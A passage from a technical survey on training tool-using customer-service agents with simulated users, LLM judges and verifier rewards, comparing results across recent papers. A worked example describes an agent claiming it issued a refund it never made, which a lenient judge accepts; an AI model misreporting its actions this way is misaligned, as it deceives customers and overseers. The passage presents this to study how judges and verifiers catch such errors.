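| Feature of the user's message | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changes approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The researchers counted these features with word lists and text patterns, so the figures are approximate. Simulated users also tended to give more details at once. A person might ask for help with "a return under Sarah", while a model supplies the full name, email address, order number and date, which leaves the agent with nothing to ask.

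A more capable model does not necessarily simulate a customer more realistically. Zhou and colleagues combined behaviour, agent success and ratings of the agent into a realism index out of 100. People scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, general ability did not reliably predict the score. Four models that developers had fine-tuned to imitate users or human-like behaviour did no better, and one of them sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. The agent succeeded less often with these four models than with people, but the researchers attributed this to poor role-playing, so a low success rate does not prove that a simulated user is realistic.

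Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared groups of people. They chose 18 retail tasks of varying difficulty and recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 for most combinations of age and dialect or country. Each person completed four tasks with a GPT-4o agent.

American participants succeeded 45.2% of the time. The simulated average was 50%, because the researchers had picked three tasks at each of six levels of simulated success, from 0% to 100%. The averages are close, but the success rates at individual levels are not. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where the simulated user had never succeeded, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three runs out of five. Part of this pattern would appear in any repeat of the experiment, whoever played the customer, because five failures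 in a row usually involve some bad luck that won't recur.

This problem doesn't affect the differences between groups, because every group worked from the same pool of tasks. Speakers of Standard American English succeeded 50.6% of the time, and speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) 39.4%. Among participants aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 points, though only 22 people in that age group spoke AAVE. The simulated results were also less accurate for AAVE speakers, with an average error of 20.3 points across the difficulty levels, compared with 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English. Differences between India, Kenya and Nigeria were small and not statistically significant.

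The choice of model for the simulated customer also matters. The same GPT-4o agent solved 67.0% of all 115 retail tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A gap that size between two different agents would look like real progress. Sonnet 4.5 may be better at playing the customer, or its training data may have included the benchmark's tasks.

A weakness of both studies is that their participants were acting. A real customer knows what she bought and what she wants, but a participant has to learn this from a page of instructions and can misread it. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated users. Real customers also make some of these mistakes, such as ambiguous requests, but others come from the role-playing.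 So the success rates with participants may underestimate those with real customers, just as the rates with simulated users may overestimate them. The evidence for differences in manner is firmer, since both studies found simulated users to be much more polite than people.

Better instructions might make simulated users more realistic, but the evidence is mixed. Seshadri and colleagues found that telling the model to be less polite reduced the error for the groups it had represented worst. Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona for GPT-5-mini based on their findings and tested it on 50 tasks. Some features moved closer to human behaviour, but others evidently got worse, since the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

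### When the test also uses a simulated user

A developer who trains an agent on conversations with simulated customers and tests it the same way can't tell whether the agent has learned to serve real people. For example, if simulated customers always mention their email address when they complain, an agent trained on them may never learn to ask for it, and a benchmark whose customers do the same will not reveal the problem.

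WRIT's training and test setups were very similar. The shop, the airline, their tools and their rules were the same, and an OpenAI model played the customer in both, GPT-5.1 in training and GPT-4.1 in the test. Gu and colleagues say they set out to specialise an agent for a known environment. A company training an agent for its own shop would want the tools and rules to match, but it would not want the agent to depend on how OpenAI's models behave as customers.

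Zhou and colleagues found a 14-point difference between people and the easiest simulated customer, which is slightly larger than WRIT's 12-point lead over the next-best dataset. The lead is still meaningful because all the datasets were tested with the same simulated customer. It could shrink or grow with people if one dataset suits GPT-4.1's behavior better than another. Neither of the studies with people trained an agent, so they don't show whether the lead would change.

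τ-bench's automatic check also often disagrees with people's judgments. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Asking a simulated user for its opinion does not solve this, since GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than people did, though it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

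Testing with users simulated by several models can show whether a result depends on one model's behavior, but not whether it depends on behavior they all share. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people play the user in a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to see whether the agents still rank the same.

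## Filtering the dialogues with a judge and training on what remains

When a simulated conversation ends, the pipeline either keeps it for training or discards it. If the tools ran on real software, a verifier can help make that choice, but many pipelines leave it to a judge that reads the whole trajectory.

### What the judge reads and returns

Moonshot's judge graded each trajectory against its task's rubric. For the lamp refund, it would receive the rubric's five items and the whole trajectory, including the tool calls and results that the customer never sees, and mark each item as passed or failed. The rubric leaves the agent some freedom in how it solves the task. *Kimi K2* does not report the judge's prompt or the share of trajectories that failed.

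Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Implicit Experience*, printed theirs. Their method, GEM, turns web pages into tool dialogues, and the open model Qwen3-32B checks each one for three kinds of fabrication:

- a tool call with a value that the agent could not have got from the conversation;
- a false statement about what the agent can do, such as refusing a request that its tools could handle;
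- a contradiction of something established earlier, such as an order number that changes between turns.

The judge gives each trajectory a 0 or 1 on each of three criteria, without an explanation, and a single bad turn fails the whole trajectory on that criterion. None of the criteria covers whether the customer got what she wanted, so an agent that looks up the lamp order, apologises and never offers a refund might pass all three.

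### A refund that never happened

Judges that do check for success can be too trusting. Suppose the agent handles the lamp complaint well until the last step. It asks for the email address, finds the order, establishes that one lamp is broken and proposes 60 dollars. The customer writes "Fine, just do it." The agent replies that it has refunded the 60 dollars and that the money will arrive within five days. She thanks it and leaves. The trajectory contains only two calls:

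```
find_orders("dana@example.com")
  -> ["7315"]
get_order("7315")
  -> lamp: quantity 2, price 60.00 each; refunds so far: none
```

The agent never called `issue_refund`. A lenient judge takes the agent's word for it, while a careful one looks for the call:

| Rubric item | Evidence in the trajectory | Lenient judge | Careful judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the order by email | First call | Pass | Pass |
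| Establishes that one lamp is broken | Customer's answer | Pass | Pass |
| Proposes 60 dollars and gets agreement | "Fine, just do it" | Pass | Pass |
| Issues one refund of 60 dollars | None, only the agent's claim | Pass | Fail |
| Announces the refund only after the tool confirms it | None | Pass | Fail |

The customer's thanks make the lenient verdict seem more plausible, but she can't see the calls either. One remedy is to require the judge to quote the tool result that supports each claim. A simpler one is to use a program to count the calls to `issue_refund`.

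A model fine-tuned on enough such trajectories will learn to respond to "just do it" with an announcement.

### The arithmetic of filtering

How many bad examples get through depends on the judge's error rates and on how often the agent succeeds. Let *p* be the share of attempts that succeed, *f* the share of failures that the judge passes, and *m* the share of successes that it rejects. The share of the kept data that is correct is then

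*p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]

A judge might be wrong about 10% of failures and 10% of successes. If the agent solves a task 40% of the time, 1,000 attempts contain 400 successes and 600 failures. The judge keeps 360 of the successes and 60 of the failures, so 86% of the kept data is correct. If the agent solves the task only 10% of the time, the same judge keeps 90 successes and 90 failures, so half of the kept data is wrong.

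| Agent's success rate | Kept per 1,000 attempts | Correct | Correct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 820 | 810 | 99% |
| 40% | 420 | 360 | 86% |
| 10% | 180 | 90 | 50% |
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 0% |

The filter multiplies the ratio of good to bad trajectories by (1 − *m*)/*f*, which is 9 here. A ratio of 2 to 3 becomes 6 to 1, and a ratio of 1 to 9 becomes 1 to 1.

Errors are therefore concentrated in the hard tasks, where the model also has the most left to learn. If a developer runs 1,000 attempts at each of the two middle tasks in the table, the harder one supplies 30% of the kept data but 60% of the errors. This difference can't be seen in an average error rate for the whole dataset.

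False passes do more damage than false rejections. On the hard task, halving the false passes to 5% raises the share of kept attempts that are correct from 50% to 67%, while halving the false rejections raises it only to 51%. A strict judge therefore makes sense if generating attempts takes little compute. One that passes 1% of failures and rejects 30% of successes would keep only 79 of the 1,000 attempts, but 70 of them would be correct. The kept attempts would be less varied, though, because a strict judge is likely to reject good solutions that look unusual.

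A second judge helps if it makes different mistakes. If its errors were independent of the first judge's, it would multiply the odds by 9 again and raise the hard task from 50% to 90%. But the second judge removes nothing if both accept the agent's claim about the refund.

Retrying a task until an attempt passes is risky because each retry is another chance for the judge to accept a wrong attempt. On an impossible task, where every attempt is wrong, a judge that passes 10% of wrong attempts will accept at least one of 16 about 81% of the time if its errors are independent. The 10% rate is only an example, and measured rates vary with the judge and the rubric.

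### Rules before the judge

A program can detect some faults consistently and with little compute, so these don't need a judge. In *TOUCAN*, Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues (2025) filtered trajectories first with rules and then with a judge. Their dataset contains about 1.5 million trajectories, in which three open models used real tools from 495 MCP servers.

The rules remove a trajectory if the agent failed to start or connect to a server, made no tool call, received an error from a tool, or mentioned a path to a local file. A program also records what share of the required tools the agent used and whether it used them in the expected order. In the lamp dialogue with the missing refund, the agent used two of the three required tools, so this check would have exposed the problem that the lenient judge missed.

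GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, then scores each trajectory from 1 to 5 for completeness (whether the agent did everything the user asked) and for conciseness (whether it did so without unnecessary steps or text). It gives a reason for each score. In one example, a user wanted an outline of a policy document, a new date throughout and footnotes in the last three sections. The agent used one of the three required tools, and the judge gave it 2 for completeness and 3 for conciseness.

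The researchers fine-tuned only on trajectories that scored at least 4 on both measures, used every required tool, and came from tasks with top scores for quality and realism. From these trajectories they drew a balanced sample of 119,300, about 8% of the full dataset.

The judge was one of the three models that had generated the trajectories, so some of the trajectories it graded were its own. The researchers compared several candidate judges with human annotators on 50 samples, but only on task scores, not trajectory scores.

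One of the rules would have caused a problem by itself. Since every ordinary trajectory had to contain a tool call, the model never saw an agent decide against using a tool. The researchers corrected for this with 40,000 examples in which the available tools did not fit the request, and here they kept only trajectories without any calls. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on a growing mix of data:

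| Training data | BFCL irrelevance | BFCL multi-turn | τ-bench retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 68.5 | 19.8 | 44.5 |
| Single-turn tasks | 46.9 | 34.4 | 37.0 |
| + requests that no tool fits | 77.9 | 30.4 | 41.6 |
| + varied versions of tasks | 75.5 | 32.5 | 43.7 |
| + multi-turn dialogues | 76.0 | 35.3 | 48.5 |

After training on single-turn tasks alone, the model was much more likely to call a tool when none was suitable. It also became worse at serving customers in τ-bench, and recovered only when the mix included longer dialogues. Even if a filter removes only bad examples, the remaining set can still teach a bad habit. *Kimi K2* reports that its model can do worse on some tasks when developers give it tools it doesn't need, which may be a related weakness.

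The full mix raised the score of the 32-billion-parameter model from 61.7 to 70.5 on version 3 of BFCL, from 38.8 to 42.3 on τ-bench and from 29.4 to 31.6 on τ²-bench. But the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 16.7 to 10.5 in τ²-bench's telecom domain. Xu and colleagues tested the additions to their data one by one but didn't test the filter, so these results don't show how much the judge contributed.

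Some pipelines don't use a judge. For *LAM SIMULATOR*, Hoang, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote request templates by hand, each with a sequence of tool calls that computes the correct answer. A language model fills in details such as names and dates, and a second model tries to answer the request with a set of tools that may differ from those in the template's sequence. A program keeps the attempt only if the final answer exactly matches the computed one and the second model corrected any tool error in its next action.

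Exact matching makes false passes rare, although an agent can still guess the right answer. It also rejects correct answers that are worded differently. The main drawback is the manual work it requires. For one of the two test environments, 30 templates yielded 400 requests. The method suits questions with one short answer better than complaints about lamps, where much depends on what the agent asks and when.

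### Whether the tool calls helped

A correct trajectory can still be a poor training example for tool use. If a strong model can already answer a question without tools but its prompt tells it to use them, it may make a few pointless calls before answering. A student model trained on that trajectory learns to make tool calls before it answers without learning what the calls are for.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenVisTool*, tested for this with questions about images, where tools can crop, enlarge or enhance part of a picture. They gave each question to Qwen3.5-9B four times without tools and kept only the questions it got right at most twice. A stronger model then answered these with tools, and the researchers discarded its wrong answers. They showed Qwen3.5-9B the stronger model's tool calls and results, without its reasoning or answer, and let it try four more times. They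 kept the trajectory if the smaller model's success rate rose by at least 25 percentage points, or at least one more correct answer out of four.

This test is lenient. If the calls are useless and the smaller model still answers correctly a quarter of the time, the trajectory will pass about a third of the time by luck. More attempts per question would make the test stricter but take more compute.

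The benefit was small. With the same amount of training, models trained on data that passed both tests scored 1.7 points higher on the researchers' own benchmark than models trained on data selected only for correct answers. Models trained on data selected only for helpful calls trailed by 3.4 points. If a developer can use only one filter, correctness is the better choice.

The full dataset of about 42,000 trajectories had a much larger effect. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B scored 33.3 without tools and 32.1 with them, so the tools did not help it. After training, it scored 45.8 with them. The calls also became more informative. The untrained model scored 44.5 when given the calls and results of a model trained on the fully filtered data, and 42.1 when given those of a model trained on correct answers alone.

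This kind of test works for tools that gather information, but a refund call is meant to change a record, so a pipeline has to check the change itself.

### Steps that rest on hidden information

A correct trajectory with useful calls may still contain steps that the student can't learn properly. Suppose a developer wants more successful attempts at the lamp task and gives the generating model a private hint with the order number. The agent skips the lookup and calls `get_order("7315")`. The order exists, the refund is right and the final records match. But the student trains on the dialogue without the hint, so it learns to produce an order number that it hasn't been given or looked up.

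Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory2Gym*, exclude such steps but keep the rest of the trajectory. They train the model to imitate a tool call only if four conditions hold:

- the attempt as a whole succeeded;
- the operations that the task requires happened in the right order;
- the call itself ran without an error;
- the tool was available to the agent, and every identifier in the call had already appeared in something the agent could see, such as a customer's message or a tool result.

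Steps that fail the last two conditions stay in the text as context, but the model isn't trained to produce them. In one dialogue, a lookup by email returns "user not found", so the agent asks for a name and ZIP code and tries another lookup. The model learns to produce this recovery, and the failed lookup is kept only to show why the recovery was needed.

The check on visible information can miss a wrong action. In an example from τ²-bench's shop, a customer asks to exchange a bottle and a lamp but then confirms only the lamp. If the agent exchanges both, the step passes the check because the agent has seen both item numbers, and the shop's software accepts the call. Only the conditions on the outcome and the order of operations can exclude this step, and only if the task specifies that the bottle should not be exchanged.

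Hu and colleagues found that the stricter selection raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average over τ-bench, τ²-bench and BFCL to 68.0, from 65.2 with a looser selection of steps from successful attempts. Each figure comes from a single run, and one airline task in τ²-bench shifts the average by 0.56 points, so the 2.8-point difference is only suggestive.

The weighting of training examples made a bigger difference. One trajectory can yield several examples, so averaging over examples gives long conversations more weight. If one trajectory yields three examples and another yields one, the first gets three quarters of the total weight. Hu and colleagues instead gave each trajectory the same weight. With the same trajectories and selected steps, the average score rose from 59.9 to 68.0, mostly because the τ²-bench score rose from 52.5 to 74.2. This was also a single run, but it suggests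 that poor weighting can hurt performance more than a poor judge.

Filtering also cannot add examples that the generator never produced. Only 10% of the 34,772 candidate trajectories contained a usable step after a genuine error, so the researchers generated more tasks around such rare situations. In a separate comparison, the additional tasks raised the average score by 3.6 points, but they also increased the amount of data.

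The complete recipe raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 25.0 to 74.2 on τ²-bench and from 27.9 to 51.1 on τ-bench. The τ-bench result includes airline tasks that had appeared in training.

### Comparing datasets on the same models

Most of these projects report gains from their own data on models they chose themselves. *Unlocking Implicit Experience* (January 2026), from Renmin University and the Chinese company Meituan, makes a more direct comparison by fine-tuning the same two models on GEM and on four public datasets.

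GEM starts from text rather than a list of tools. The researchers sampled about 250,000 passages from a large collection of web pages and found that around 14% described a multi-step procedure, such as claiming hospital costs. The language model GLM-4.6 extracts the steps from such a passage and invents tools that could carry them out. It then writes the entire dialogue in one pass, including the user's messages, the agent's calls and the tools' results. In one dialogue based on a text about photo editing, the tool accepts font sizes from 8 to 96 points, and the agent has to refuse a larger size and suggest an alternative.

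GLM-4.6 then rewrites each dialogue to make it harder. This raises the average number of tool calls from about 8 to 16 and lengthens the dialogue from 30 to 46 messages. A program checks that each call names an existing tool and has arguments of the right type, and the judge looks for the three kinds of fabrication.

The table shows the scores on BFCL's multi-turn part and on two domains of τ²-bench, where each figure is an average over four attempts per task:

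| Training data | BFCL, 8B | Retail, 8B | Airline, 8B | BFCL, 32B | Retail, 32B | Airline, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3) | 18.0 | 38.2 | 13.0 | 28.4 | 43.2 | 21.0 |
| APIGen-MT | 21.0 | 42.5 | 23.5 | 29.5 | 44.5 | 36.0 |
| Simia | – | 43.2 | 35.5 | – | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| TOUCAN | 21.9 | 26.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 43.9 | 30.0 |
| MUA | 21.1 | 30.3 | 20.5 | 26.3 | 49.6 | 33.0 |
| GEM | 30.3 | 44.5 | 22.0 | 44.9 | 55.5 | 35.5 |

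GEM did best on BFCL and in retail at both sizes. With GEM, the 32-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4.1, which scored 38.9 on the same BFCL items. Simia led in the airline domain, especially with the smaller model. Simia and APIGen-MT both use τ-bench's own shop and airline, which gave them an advantage that GEM lacked. The researchers left out Simia's BFCL results, which they described as generally low.

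GEM scored higher than TOUCAN in every column, although its tool results were invented and TOUCAN's came from real tools. This fits the earlier finding that using real tool results does not determine how good a dataset is. Training on TOUCAN lowered the smaller model's retail score by 12 points, whereas the TOUCAN paper reported gains in retail. Those gains came from training an older and weaker series of models on a different selection of the data, so the same dataset may help one model and hurt another.

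The datasets also differed in size. GEM had 10,000 dialogues, while the samples from Simia and TOUCAN had 50,000 each. But TOUCAN's dialogues average about 6 messages, so its sample had about 310,000 messages, while GEM had 460,000. APIGen-MT, with 5,000 dialogues of about 18 messages, had fewer than 100,000. GEM's lead may be partly due to its longer dialogues.

The same paper has one of the few direct tests of what a judge adds. The researchers trained both models on GEM data again, once without the judge and once without the rewriting step:

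| GEM data | BFCL, 8B | Retail, 8B | Airline, 8B | BFCL, 32B | Retail, 32B | Airline, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 30.3 | 44.5 | 22.0 | 44.9 | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| Without the judge | 27.4 | 42.8 | 22.0 | 44.3 | 56.8 | 35.0 |
| Without rewriting | 26.0 | 41.2 | 25.0 | 32.5 | 40.4 | 31.0 |

Filtering with the judge raised the smaller model's BFCL score by 2.9 points but barely changed the larger model's. The larger model's retail score was slightly better without the judge. With 800 test items, a score near 30% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so even the smaller model's gain could be partly luck. Rewriting helped the larger model far more, raising its BFCL score by 12 points.

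The arithmetic above suggests a reason. If GLM-4.6 rarely fabricates anything, most of its dialogues are sound before filtering, so the judge has little to remove. The result is therefore weak evidence about pipelines in which the agent often fails and the judge has to find the successes.

### Kimi K2's scores

Moonshot tested K2 against other models of mid-2025, all without extended reasoning. The table shows the τ²-bench domains, the average over all τ²-bench tasks, and the English version of ACEBench:

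| Model | Retail | Airline | Telecom | All τ²-bench | ACEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 70.6 | 56.5 | 65.8 | 66.1 | 76.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 81.8 | 60.0 | 57.0 | 67.6 | 75.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.8 | 54.5 | 38.6 | 54.4 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.1 | 39.0 | 32.5 | 48.8 | 72.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.3 | 42.5 | 16.9 | 41.0 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 57.0 | 26.5 | 22.1 | 37.3 | 70.5 |

The main text of *Kimi K2* describes the model's scores of 66.1 on τ²-bench and 76.5 on ACEBench as "substantially outperforming all baselines". The report's own figures contradict this, since Claude Opus 4 scored 67.6 on τ²-bench and GPT-4.1 scored 80.1 on ACEBench. An appendix more modestly calls K2 "competitive with GPT-4.1" on ACEBench.

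K2 led the open models on both benchmarks, by 17 points on τ²-bench. Much of its advantage came from telecom, where it beat every other model in the table by at least 8 points. In retail, it was only slightly ahead of DeepSeek-V3 and well behind Claude Opus 4.

Moonshot's report doesn't compare K2 with a version trained without the dialogues, or with one trained on dialogues that no judge had filtered, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the filtered dialogues. The gap between K2 and DeepSeek-V3 doesn't isolate it either, because K2 is also larger and differs in its original training text, its other fine-tuning data and its reinforcement learning. The controlled evidence for synthetic tool dialogues comes from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, while K2 has about a trillion.

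## Rewards from unit tests and state checks

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each attempt that the policy makes. If a verifier computes the reward, developers call it a verifiable reward.

### From an attempt to a number

The verifier for mathematics is the simplest. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng et al., 2026), an openly documented training recipe from Amazon, usually has the model put its final answer in a box. A program extracts the answer, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the reference. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, regardless of the reasoning.

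For programming problems, the verifier takes the last block of code in the answer and runs it in a sandbox against up to 50 unit tests. The attempt gets a reward of 1 only if every test passes. If a problem has more than 50 tests, the verifier uses the same 50 for every attempt so that the rewards are comparable. For larger software tasks, the agent edits files and runs commands in the sandbox, and the tests then run on the result.

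A sandbox sometimes crashes before the tests have run. Chang and colleagues remove such attempts from the group before they compute the mean reward, because counting a crash as a failure would train the model to make that attempt less likely, although it may have had nothing wrong with it. If four attempts at a task end in one success, two failures and a crash, the mean is 1/3, so the success gets an advantage of +0.67 and each failure gets −0.33.

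For tool use, the verifier compares the final database with the one that the task requires. A state check for the lamp refund could look like this:

```
def verify(before, after):
    expected = copy(before)
    expected["7315"].refunded = {"lamp": 1, "amount": 60.00}
    return 1 if after == expected else 0
```

The state check copies the records from before the conversation and adds the one change the task calls for. Any other difference in the records after the conversation, such as an escalation or a change to another customer's order, gives a reward of 0.

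### The refund under a state check

This check catches the false claim that deceived the lenient judge, because the order still shows no refund. But it ignores everything that leaves no trace in the records:

| What the agent does | Refund on record | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about the damage, gets agreement, refunds 60 dollars | 60 dollars | 1 |
| Announces a refund but never issues it | None | 0 |
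| Guesses that one lamp broke and refunds 60 dollars without asking | 60 dollars | 1 |
| Refunds 60 dollars and sends a rude, confusing message | 60 dollars | 1 |

The third agent broke the shop's rule about agreeing on the amount, and the fourth was neither courteous nor clear. Reinforcement learning on this reward does not train the policy to avoid either fault.

A verifier can also read the messages, but an agent can easily write something untrue in them. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (*Veritas*, 2026) had a coding agent write verifiers and told it to go by the database rather than the messages whenever the records bear on a requirement. In one customer-service task, a verifier written without this instruction accepted an attempt because a date of birth appeared in the dialogue, although the database had no record of an identity check.

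Another remedy is to make the missing step leave a record. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) added a tool to τ³-bench, a later version of the τ-bench tests. The agent uses this tool to request the user's permission and receives it as structured data. With such a tool in the lamp shop, a program could check that the customer agreed to 60 dollars before the refund.

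The researchers also labelled ordinary τ³-bench trajectories for broken company rules, because the benchmark's annotations mainly cover outcomes. They found at least one violation in 123 of 164 attempts by GLM-4.7-Flash and in 151 of 163 by Qwen3-30B-A3B. These counts include failed attempts, so they don't measure how many violations a state check would have rewarded.

### Kimi K2's verifiable tasks

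Moonshot collected verifiable tasks that included mathematics, science and logic problems. It took the mathematics and science questions from experts, open datasets and question-answer pairs it extracted from existing material. It tagged these questions by subject so that it could add more to any subject that had too few. The logic tasks included Sudoku, number puzzles, Morse code and questions that require combining several tables.

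For competitive programming, the company took problems from open datasets and generated others. To make the rewards more reliable, it searched the model's original training text for human-written unit tests.

The software engineering tasks came from GitHub, where developers report problems as issues and propose code changes as pull requests. Moonshot paired issues with executable tests, which checked whether the agent had fixed the problem described in the issue. The company could test many attempts in parallel in its more than 10,000 sandboxes.

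The reward depended on length as well as correctness. K2 had a length budget for each type of task, and an answer that exceeded it was cut off and penalised, even if its reasoning could have led to a correct answer.

The verifiable tasks described in *Kimi K2* don't include customer service tasks checked by comparing database states. The report gives no scores from before and after this training, so it can't show how much the verifiable rewards contributed.

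### Rufus-Air and a single binary check

Chang and colleagues do report such scores. They trained GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion parameters, in eight stages and tested it before and after each one. Four of the stages relied entirely on verifiers:

| Stage | Verifier | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Mostly exact answers | GPQA (science questions) | 68.2 | 73.5 |
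| Programming | Unit tests | LiveCodeBench | 68.6 | 75.9 |
| General tool use | Final state | MCP-Atlas | 34.95 | 42.75 |
| General tool use | Final state | τ²-bench retail | 74.0 | 83.8 |
| Software engineering | Tests in a sandbox | SWE-bench Verified | 65.6 | 67.8 |

The tool-use stage took its tasks from *Agent World Model* (2026), a project that generates synthetic environments. Each environment has a database, tools that change it and a verification function for every task. In a simulated music service, for example, the agent has to create a playlist of an artist's most popular tracks. *Agent World Model* also used a judge and a reward for correct format. Chang and colleagues dropped both and gave a reward of 1 if the final state met the task's criteria and 0 otherwise.

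They compensated by discarding tasks that the policy solved almost every time and tasks that neither the policy nor a strong model ever solved, because the unsolved ones might be broken. About 2,000 of the 10,000 tasks remained.

The stage raised the score on MCP-Atlas, a test with real MCP servers, by 7.80 points and the retail score by 9.80 points. Scores in mathematics, science, programming and instruction following held steady or rose slightly.

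The MCP-Atlas result is useful because it shows that the policy improved under a different kind of scoring from the one it trained on. MCP-Atlas uses a judge that compares answers with a list of facts. That judge is somewhat inconsistent, though. When Zhang and colleagues gave it identical input twice for each of 500 tasks, its verdict changed on 72.

The retail gain is harder to interpret. The model's earlier fine-tuning data included AReaL-tau2-data, so it had probably already seen similar tasks. Reinforcement learning may have made existing skills more reliable. Chang and colleagues also did not run a comparison with the judge left in, so their result shows that a binary state check can be enough, but not that it is better.

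### Finding out what caused a failure

If every attempt at a task fails, either the agent or the task may be at fault. Chang and colleagues discard such tasks without determining which. In *WEFT*, Mao, He and colleagues (2026) try to identify the cause and fix it.

In one paper, researchers generated 8,172 simulated services with 64,755 tools, along with subtasks that a program can check separately. They linked these subtasks into 11,884 longer tasks, with a median of 20 subtasks each. A language model writes the checks from the task's requirements and one successful attempt. The checks examine changes to the records and the results of tool calls, so later attempts can pass without repeating the same steps.

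After a round of attempts, another language model reads the trajectories, check results and final records. It assigns each failure to the policy, the environment, the task or the verifier. In the lamp shop, the four cases might look like this:

| Source of the failure | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The agent announces a refund but never issues it | None |
| Environment | The refund tool returns an error for a valid call | Fix the tool's code |
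| Task | The customer knows neither her order number nor her email address | Change the task or the starting records |
| Verifier | The check accepts a refund only for the lamp listed first | Fix the check |

If the policy alone caused the failure, the task stays unchanged. Otherwise, a model revises the faulty part, and new attempts test whether the revision worked.

Three rounds of repairs reduced the share of tool calls that returned an error from 1.76% to 0.96%, a drop of 45.5%. These rates cover the successful trajectories that the teacher model, Kimi K3, produced for fine-tuning, including errors it recovered from, but not the trained model's own calls. Models trained on the repaired data improved by 3.65 to 5.25 points on three benchmarks, with the same tasks and number of attempts. The repairs changed tools, tasks and verifiers together, so the contribution of better verifiers is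 unknown.

### Credit for each subtask

A task with 20 subtasks is hard to score as a single success or failure. If an agent completes each subtask 90% of the time, independently of the others, it completes all 20 only 12% of the time. *WEFT* therefore scores a trajectory by the share of checkpoints it passes, where each *r* is 1 or 0 and *K* is the number of checkpoints:

*R* = (*r*₁ + … + *r*ₖ) / *K*

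This score gives partial credit, but it is too coarse to train on. Suppose a customer wants a corrected delivery address, a replacement bulb and a refund for a lamp. An agent that gets only the address wrong scores 2/3. If the average score is 1/2, every call in the trajectory receives an advantage of about +0.17, so training makes the wrong address more likely along with the correct refund.

Mao and colleagues instead compute the advantage separately for each subtask. When the policy reaches the address change, it makes several attempts from the same conversation and identical copies of the records. Each attempt earns 1 or 0 for this subtask alone. If two out of four succeed, an attempt that enters the wrong address gets a negative advantage, whatever happened with the refund. The system then continues from a randomly chosen success, or from a failure if none succeeded.

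They compared this method with training on the score for the whole trajectory, using models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Claw-Eval is a broader test of autonomous agents:

| Training | BFCL, 8B | τ²-bench, 8B | Claw-Eval, 8B | BFCL, 14B | τ²-bench, 14B | Claw-Eval, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 52.0 | 59.7 | 31.2 | 59.7 | 64.0 | 35.2 |
| + reward for the whole trajectory | 52.3 | 56.6 | 34.9 | 60.5 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
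| + reward for each subtask | 52.3 | 62.3 | 35.8 | 62.2 | 67.6 | 43.8 |

Reinforcement learning with whole-trajectory rewards lowered the τ²-bench score at both model sizes, while subtask rewards raised it. Training with a sound verifier can therefore still make a model worse at serving customers if it credits the wrong actions. Subtask rewards still give full credit to an action that completes one subtask but causes trouble in a later one. They also require software that can copy and restore the records at any point.

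The same division into subtasks also helped with fine-tuning data. When the teacher failed at a subtask, the system restored the records and let it retry only that subtask, up to three times. If the teacher had a 90% chance of success at each subtask, it would complete nearly all 20-subtask tasks with four tries per subtask, but only about 40% with four tries at the whole task. Even with the number of accepted trajectories held equal, data from the partial retries raised scores by about 2 points on two of the three benchmarks.

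Checking results also allows the same task to be presented in different forms, either as a complete request or gradually through a dialogue with a simulated user. On Toolathlon-Verified, a test of long tasks with many tools, training on complete requests gave a score of 27.8, training on dialogues gave 19.4, and training on both gave 32.4. Adding the dialogues therefore helped, even though they were less effective on their own.

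### Comparing the verifier with a judge

Before reinforcement learning, Mao and colleagues tested the verifiers of 5,000 candidate tasks. A model made 16 attempts at each task, and both the verifier and a judge with a rubric scored them. They kept a task only if the two sets of scores correlated strongly enough, which left 1,954 tasks (39%). They used the judge only for this filtering, and all rewards came from the verifiers.

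The 61% figure may include sound verifiers, because the judge can be mistaken and because no correlation can be measured when all 16 attempts get the same score. Agreement doesn't prove that a verifier is correct either, since it and the judge may accept the same wrong result. Mao and colleagues did not train on the unfiltered tasks for comparison, so the benefit of filtering is uncertain.

### Which way verifiers err

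Like judges, verifiers reject some correct solutions and pass some incorrect ones. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and found that the balance between these two errors depends on what the verifier tests and who wrote it.

When answer checkers make mistakes, they mostly reject correct answers. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers, often because of notation. For example, a checker that compares text may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different. On general science questions, checkers reject 42% to 65% of correct answers.

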